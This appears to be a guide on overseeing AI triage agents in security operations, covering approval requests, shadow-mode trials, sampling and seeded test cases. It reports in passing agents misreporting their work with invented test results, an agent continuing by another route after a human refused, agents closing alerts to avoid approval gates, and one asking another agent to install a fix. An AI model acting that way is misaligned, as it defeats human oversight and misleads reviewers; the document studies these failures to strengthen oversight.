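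### Whether reviewers can explain their decisions

A team might require reviewers to write a reason so that they look at the evidence before they answer. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that explaining a decision is harder than it sounds. They gave 12 full-time analysts six alerts that the analysts' own SOC had received some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual access to the logs and the list of company devices, and no AI. They decided whether each alert was real and explained why.

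Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were right, but only 22 (31%) had a technically valid explanation. Some analysts repeated the alert's name or pasted the tool's output. One wrote "action was prevented, it is OK". Results varied a lot between alerts. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained why, using the scanner's identifier and the device list. For another false alarm, 11 were right but only one gave a valid explanation.

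Analysts who were more confident or more experienced did not reliably give better explanations. The three who did best compared several log fields and checked them against the device list. Many analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the device list, and they had not found it in the roughly five minutes they had for each alert. If the request showed the device's owner and purpose next to the alert, analysts would not have to search for them.

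These results cover one SOC and only six alerts, but they are a good reason not to treat a written justification as proof of a careful check, since people can write anything in the box. A poor explanation also doesn't prove that a decision is wrong. A system that rejected every verdict without a valid explanation would have thrown out 38 of the 60 correct ones.

It is probably better to ask the reviewer for something specific, such as selecting the piece of evidence that decided the matter and writing one sentence about what it shows. If the sentence only repeats the request's title, the system can ask the reviewer to look again.

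### What a request should contain

A request should show the effect of the action, the evidence for and against it, whether the team can undo it, and what happens if nobody answers. The reviewer should be able to change the proposal and should have to give a reason. The system must then carry out exactly the action the reviewer approved.

The next table shows two ways to request approval for the invoice patch that rejects accented letters. All the figures are invented.

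| Part of the request | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Apply security patch to the upload code? | Install patch version 7f3a on the three invoice servers. |
| Effect | Not shown | The known attack stops working. In a replay of last week's 4,000 uploads, the patch rejected 60, all with accented letters in the file name. |
| Evidence for | Confidence 96%, all tests passed | On a copy of the service, the attack read a forbidden file before the patch and failed after it. All 212 existing tests pass. |
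| Evidence against | Not shown | The 60 rejected uploads look legitimate. The agent has not tried an attack that uses a full file path. |
| Undo | Not shown | Takes two minutes but reopens the hole. Customers must resend rejected invoices. |
| If nobody answers | Not shown | The patch waits. At 3 a.m. the system switches off invoice uploads and calls the engineer on duty. |
| Possible answers | Approve or reject | Approve, change and retest, refuse this patch, or refuse this approach. Select the evidence that decided it. |
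| What approval covers | Not shown | This version on these three servers, until noon. |

An engineer who gets the poor request has little to judge by except the agent's confidence, and will probably approve it. The same engineer can use the good request to see the problem with accented letters in a few seconds, tell the agent to allow them, and ask for a test with a full file path.

The effect and the evidence in an approval request should come from test records and logs, not from the agent's description, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11% of the reports where they could tell how it reacted to the harm.

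The request should show the agent's recommendation after the evidence, or hide it until the reviewer has formed a view, because analysts in the Microsoft trial missed more attacks when they saw a wrong "harmless" verdict. A separate agent should look for evidence against the action, as in AIDA. If it finds none, the request should list what it tried rather than give a standard warning that "unforeseen effects are possible", which reviewers would soon stop reading because it would appear on every request.

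Reviewers need to know what will happen if they don't respond. If they can only veto the action, the request should say so at the top. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with a way to undo the action afterwards.

A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and continued the task another way. This may be harmless if the person objected only to one command, but it defeats the purpose of refusing if they meant that the agent should not touch the customer database at all. The request should offer both kinds of refusal, and the system should enforce the broader one by removing the agent's access.

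When the reviewer changes a patch, the system should rerun every test and show the results before anyone approves the new version, because a quick edit can introduce a new mistake. For login code, a colleague who did not make the edit should give the final approval.

To make sure it carries out the approved action, the system can store a hash of the patch with the list of servers and the settings. Just before installation, it checks all three against the stored values, and if any differ, it stops and sends a new request. For a command such as "python3 setup.py", the hash has to cover the contents of the script, because the agent or an attacker could change the file after approval without changing the command.

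### Which features researchers have tested

Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports describing the action, its history and its effect in the request. Most of the request's other parts are based on advice, and none of these studies tested the complete request with security analysts.

| Feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Testers in Anthropic's study caught less after many requests. Cutting requests from 18 to 10 did not help Yan's participants. |
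| Exact details, original restriction and history | Tested. Together they cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. |
| A statement of the combined effect | Tested, but the further improvement was uncertain. |
| Evidence against the action | Not tested as a separate feature. |
| Whether the team can undo the action | Advised by Salerno and colleagues. |
| What happens if nobody answers | Not tested. Yan's countdown is a suggestion. |
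| Letting the reviewer change the proposal | Not tested. |
| Requiring a reason | Moosmann and colleagues measured the quality of reasons, not whether writing them improves verdicts. |
| Carrying out exactly what the reviewer approved | Advised by Hossain and colleagues, who did not test it separately. |

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomized classroom experiment in which students had to give reasons for their decisions about an AI's writing suggestions, some of which were deliberately flawed. Analysts with a queue of alerts work under different pressure, so a security team would need to run its own trial of requiring reasons.

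The untested features need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test a hash comparison like any other software check, by altering a patch after approval and confirming that the installation stops. To find out whether a list of counterevidence makes reviewers more careful, a team has to watch what they catch, because the effect depends on how they read the list.

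## Testing the system and changing how much it does alone

Reviewers who see an agent's verdict tend to agree with it, so a team can learn most about the agent before anyone relies on it. In shadow mode, the agent works on live alerts while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. The agent's verdicts have no effect, and analysts can't see them. This gives the team two independent answers for every alert and costs little beyond the computing.

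Shadow mode is usually the first of several stages. *Autonomous SOC* (2026), a guide from the security company Abnormal AI, recommends following it with actions that a person approves, and then with automatic response and a plan for undoing mistakes.

The team should begin with one alert type that is frequent and mostly harmless, because an agent that handles one type well may fail on another. *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, by Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, reports that when the data company Databricks gave all its low-severity alerts to a model with a single prompt, the model escalated half of them. Databricks then built 17 agents, one for each alert source, because normal activity looks different in each. Low-severity alerts were also a fairly safe place to start, because analysts had reached them only when they had time and many would otherwise have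 gone uninvestigated.

### Conditions for moving forward and back

Suppose a rule raises 400 alerts a week about logins from unusual countries, nearly all caused by traveling employees. The next table shows conditions a team might set for this alert type. The numbers are illustrative. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their trust thresholds, mentioned earlier, only in a simulated network.

| Stage | What people do | Move forward when | Move back when |
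|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decide every alert without seeing the agent's verdict | The agent has closed 3,000 alerts with no real attack among them, and has escalated all 60 planted attacks | Not applicable |
| Approval of every decision | Confirm or change each verdict before it takes effect | For four weeks, reviewers find no wrongly closed attack and catch most of the wrong verdicts planted in their queue | The agent tries to close a real attack |
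| Sampled review | Check all escalations and 40 closures a week | This is the last stage | A check finds a wrongly closed attack, or the agent misses two planted attacks in a month |

Shadow mode would take about eight weeks here. In the approval stage that follows, people start seeing the agent's verdicts, so this stage tests them as much as it tests the agent.

The university SOC described earlier used a less formal condition. The two researchers who built the companion first used it on their own tickets. Once the two felt comfortable relying on its output, Banstola and colleagues offered it to analysts the managers considered experienced. That was reasonable for an optional tool whose reports a person always read. A team that plans to stop reading most closures needs a condition that doesn't depend on how comfortable people feel.

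### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent wrongly closes a share *p* of alerts, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of roughly 3/*n*. 300 checks with no errors therefore support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If the checks find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

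The team can convert the bound into a number of alerts. At 400 alerts a week, an error rate of 1% would mean about 200 wrongly closed alerts a year, and 0.1% would mean about 20. The team can then ask whether it could accept 20 a year.

The *AI SOC Deployment Playbook* from UnderDefense, which runs security monitoring for other organizations, requires far less evidence. It proposes 5 to 15 tests before an alert type moves to the next level of autonomy. Even if the agent passes every test, its error rate could be as high as 45% after five tests and 18% after 15. A few tests can reveal a broken connection or a missing permission, but they aren't enough to justify letting the agent close alerts that nobody reviews.

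The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty alerts from one employee's trip to Japan are closer to one case than to fifty. The same problem affected ALERT-BENCH, where two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts. A team should therefore count separate incidents rather than individual alerts.

Rare alert types may never provide enough cases. At five alerts a week, collecting 3,000 would take more than 11 years. People can keep deciding these alerts, which would take less than an hour a week at ten minutes each.

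### What agreement with analysts measures

Teams often report a trial's result as the share of cases where the agent and the analysts agreed. Salesforce, for example, tested its triage agent on past security cases before using it in production and found roughly 95% agreement.

For an agreement rate *a* on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). The 85% agreement rate that Elastic measured on 764 bug reports has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. This margin covers only chance variation in which cases were sampled and does not measure whether the analysts were right.

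An agent and an analyst can agree more often as the agent becomes less useful as a second opinion. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of two-way decisions. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every decision but are still wrong on 10% of them. A senior analyst can check for shared mistakes by deciding all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements again, without knowing either earlier verdict.

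Testing an agent on the cases used to tune it also makes the result look better. Elastic adjusted its bug-report rules over five rounds on the same 300 reports, which raised agreement from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. It then ran the system on its full history of over 3,300 reports and found problems that had not shown up in the smaller sample. The system accepted too many reports of injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command, and rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. If 300 reports were spread evenly over ten categories, each category would have only 30, and an 85% result on 30 reports has a margin of error of about 13 points.

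Elastic then used the full history for more tuning, so the 764 reports were probably not new to the system either. A cleaner test would set aside the most recent reports and use them only once, after tuning is finished.

The figures from Elastic's own SOC have a different weakness. Elastic reports that agreement between the agents' verdicts and the analysts' reasons for closing cases rose from 60% to 92% as it gave the agents more context, such as written instructions for each detection rule and the outcomes of past cases, while keeping the same model. The extra context may well have helped a great deal, but some of the increase could come from analysts accepting verdicts that they would once have ignored. When agreement was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries, so their decisions were largely independent. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the summaries, and Elastic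 had added a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct". Running a few hundred alerts in shadow mode again would show how much of the increase came from analysts accepting the AI's verdicts.

Elastic's SOC has also decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, and has published the agents' accuracy at each level of confidence. Starting with the cases where an agent is most confident makes sense if higher confidence goes with fewer errors. The team can check this only by comparing the agent's answers with verdicts from analysts who have not seen them.

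### Agents that close too much

Approval requirements don't protect against an agent that never asks for approval. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* points out that a triage agent that calls every alert a false positive will never trigger a gate, because it is allowed to close alerts. Such an agent would also pass the first half of the shadow-mode test above if no real attack occurred in those eight weeks, which is why the test includes planted attacks.

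Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such an agent either. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts, closing every alert would be 99.9% accurate. Rapid7 (2025) advertises a figure of 99.93% for its AI triage, but that alone doesn't show that the product catches attacks. Scanner (2026), a company that sells log-search software, tested a model on 348 known false positives and one true positive, so an agent that closed all 349 alerts would have scored 99.7%.

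*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which alerts analysts should see, and counted both kinds of error. The model removed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. Some of those attacks still reached analysts through other alerts, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection tools had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue completely.

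Feedback from analysts can make the problem worse. Databricks' agents have triaged over 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2% of them, or about 580. Analysts label the escalated alerts, and Shapton and colleagues use the labels to tune the agents and test new prompts. These labels correct false alarms but not wrongly closed attacks, so repeated tuning could gradually teach the agents to close too many alerts. Until analysts also label closed alerts, as Databricks plans, the company can measure the agents' precision but not their recall.

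Anthropic (2026) describes a similar gap in its own security team. The share of alerts that were false positives fell from about a third to 7% after the team introduced its triage agent. The team tracks its disagreements with the agent but is still working out how to measure how often the agent misses something an analyst would have caught.

### Why random samples miss rare attacks

Checking a random sample of closed alerts finds few wrongly closed attacks when such attacks are rare. If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a week and 10 of them are attacks, a 2% sample contains 200 alerts and, on average, 0.2 attacks. At ten minutes an alert, reviewers would work 33 hours a week and find about one attack every five weeks, while the agent closed 50. They would have a 45% chance of finding none in four weeks.

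Reviewers who check the sample would also be slow to notice that the agent had become worse. If the number of missed attacks doubled to 20 a week, there would still be about a 40% chance that reviewers found no more than one of them over five weeks.

A team can find more missed attacks by checking a larger share of the closures where mistakes are most likely, such as those that followed empty searches or involved administrators. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed attacks are among the 1,000 closures with the weakest evidence. If reviewers check 150 of those and 50 of the other 9,000, they will find about 1.2 attacks a week, six times as many as before, for the same amount of work. They should still pick alerts at random within each group. The team can then estimate the total by counting each missed attack found in the first group as 6.7 and each one found in the second as 180. Because a single missed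 attack found in the second group would add 180 to the estimate, it is a reason to investigate further.

Kaspersky's monitoring service has used sampled review for some years. Soldatov (2024), in *Will AI replace SOC analysts?*, describes a machine-learning filter, older than today's language-model agents, that handles about 30% of the service's alerts. Staff recheck about 10% of its verdicts and retrain it if the error rate exceeds a limit; Soldatov gives 2% as an example. They also exclude the most critical detection rules from the filter and check samples of the human analysts' verdicts.

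Even a 2% limit on wrong closures can hide many alerts about real incidents when the volume is high. Kaspersky counted 431,512 alerts in 2023 and linked 32,294 of them to real incidents. If the filter had closed 30% of that year's alerts and 2% of those closures were wrong, it would have hidden about 2,600 alerts about real incidents. A team should therefore decide how many missed attacks it can accept before working out the percentage.

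### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a case with a known answer that the team places in the queue. Seeded cases provide evidence about missed attacks much faster than sampling. With the 2% sample above, a team would need almost five years to find 50 wrongly closed attacks, but it could plant 50 test cases in three months at four a week.

If the agent catches 40 of the 50, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 cases. The team should also run some cases several times, because a model's answers can vary and a single run will usually not reveal that the agent misses an attack on one run in ten.

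A planted alert needs matching evidence in the logs. Agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed alerts after searches that found nothing, so an invented alert with no activity in the logs would mostly test whether the system does the same. Testers can carry out a harmless version of the attack on a spare computer, or replay an old attack with new dates, names and addresses. A few people outside the reviewing team should keep the list of planted cases, and the system must not isolate real computers or disable real accounts in response to these cases.

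The main risk of testing with planted attacks is that they differ from real ones. Teams usually base them on attacks that were already detected, which may be easier to spot than those that went unnoticed. If the test computers all have similar names, both agents and reviewers may learn to recognize them. A high score then shows only that the agent can find the planted attacks.

Real misses can help correct this. When the team learns of an attack in another way, such as a call from a customer, it should check what the agent did with any earlier alerts about it. These cases will be too few to calculate an error rate, but each can be a model for new test cases.

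### Checking the reviewers

The approval stage is useful only if the reviewers catch errors, so they need to be tested with seeded cases too. Some of these should be real attacks wrongly labeled "harmless", because Bono found that analysts were less diligent about emails the agent had called harmless.

Routine records can give earlier warnings, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
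|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises towards 100% | The agent has improved |
| Time per decision | Hard cases take the same few seconds as easy ones | The requests have become clearer |
| Reversals | People later undo many of the actions they approved | New information arrived after the approval |
| Seeded cases missed | Reviewers approve more planted errors than before | The new test cases are harder |
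| Age of the queue | The oldest request gets older every week | A colleague is on leave |

The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. If an agent is right 99 times out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of its requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves all 100. A low reversal rate may also mean only that nobody has noticed the mistakes. Seeded cases are the only measure in the table that directly tests whether reviewers catch errors.

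Elastic also suggests recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence or read only the summary, and whether quickly approved actions turn out worse than carefully reviewed ones. A team could use that comparison to decide whether fast approvals are a problem. If both groups of actions turn out equally well, the fast reviewers may just be experienced.

Managers should be careful about judging individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors has a detection rate of 80% with a margin of roughly 25 points, so someone who catches 6 may be just as good. Managers should instead combine the whole team's results and respond to a poor score by changing the work, for example by sending fewer requests or hiding the agent's verdict until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers learn that their results on planted errors affect their pay, they may try harder to spot tests than attacks.

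### Retesting after a change

A team's evidence applies to the system it tested. A new model, tool or permission can change what an agent does even if its instructions stay the same, so the team needs to run a new trial after each such change before restoring the agent's autonomy.

Elastic recommends writing down the method of investigation separately from the model, including the rules for weighing evidence and escalating. It argues that a team can then change models without starting again from nothing, because the new model needs only a targeted check that it follows the method as well as the old one did. Results from ALERT-BENCH offer some support. Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA system scored 0.952 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall when run with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. With the model they used in their main tests, it scored 0.958 on the full set of alerts.

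That is encouraging for verdicts, but a written method doesn't cover everything an agent might do. After its model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to install a fix. Testing its verdicts on old alerts would probably not have revealed this behavior. The trial should therefore also give the agent its real tools in an isolated copy of the system for a period, and people should read the record of everything it tried to do.

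The team can run the old and new versions on the same saved alerts and review only the alerts where their verdicts differ. If they differ on 40 of 3,000 alerts, people only have to examine those 40. This doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the team should also test the new version on fresh seeded cases. The team can then run it briefly in shadow mode to see how it handles current alerts.

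Some changes are outside the team's control, such as attackers adopting new methods or the company opening an office in a country whose logins used to be suspicious. A sudden shift in the share of alerts that the agent escalates is an easy-to-monitor sign of such changes. If the share falls from 5% to 1% in a week and nobody has changed the detection rule, the team should go back to approving every decision for that alert type until it knows why.

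Elastic writes that trust built up over months can be "revoked in seconds". A team can change an agent's permissions that fast, but its analysts also need time for the extra work. Returning 400 alerts a week to people, at ten minutes each, adds 67 hours of work a week, close to two full-time jobs. If the company has already moved those analysts elsewhere, the alerts will wait in a queue or reviewers will approve them without reading them. Before a team lets an agent close alerts alone, it should decide who would review them if the agent lost that permission, and which alert types those people would read first if they couldn't read them all.
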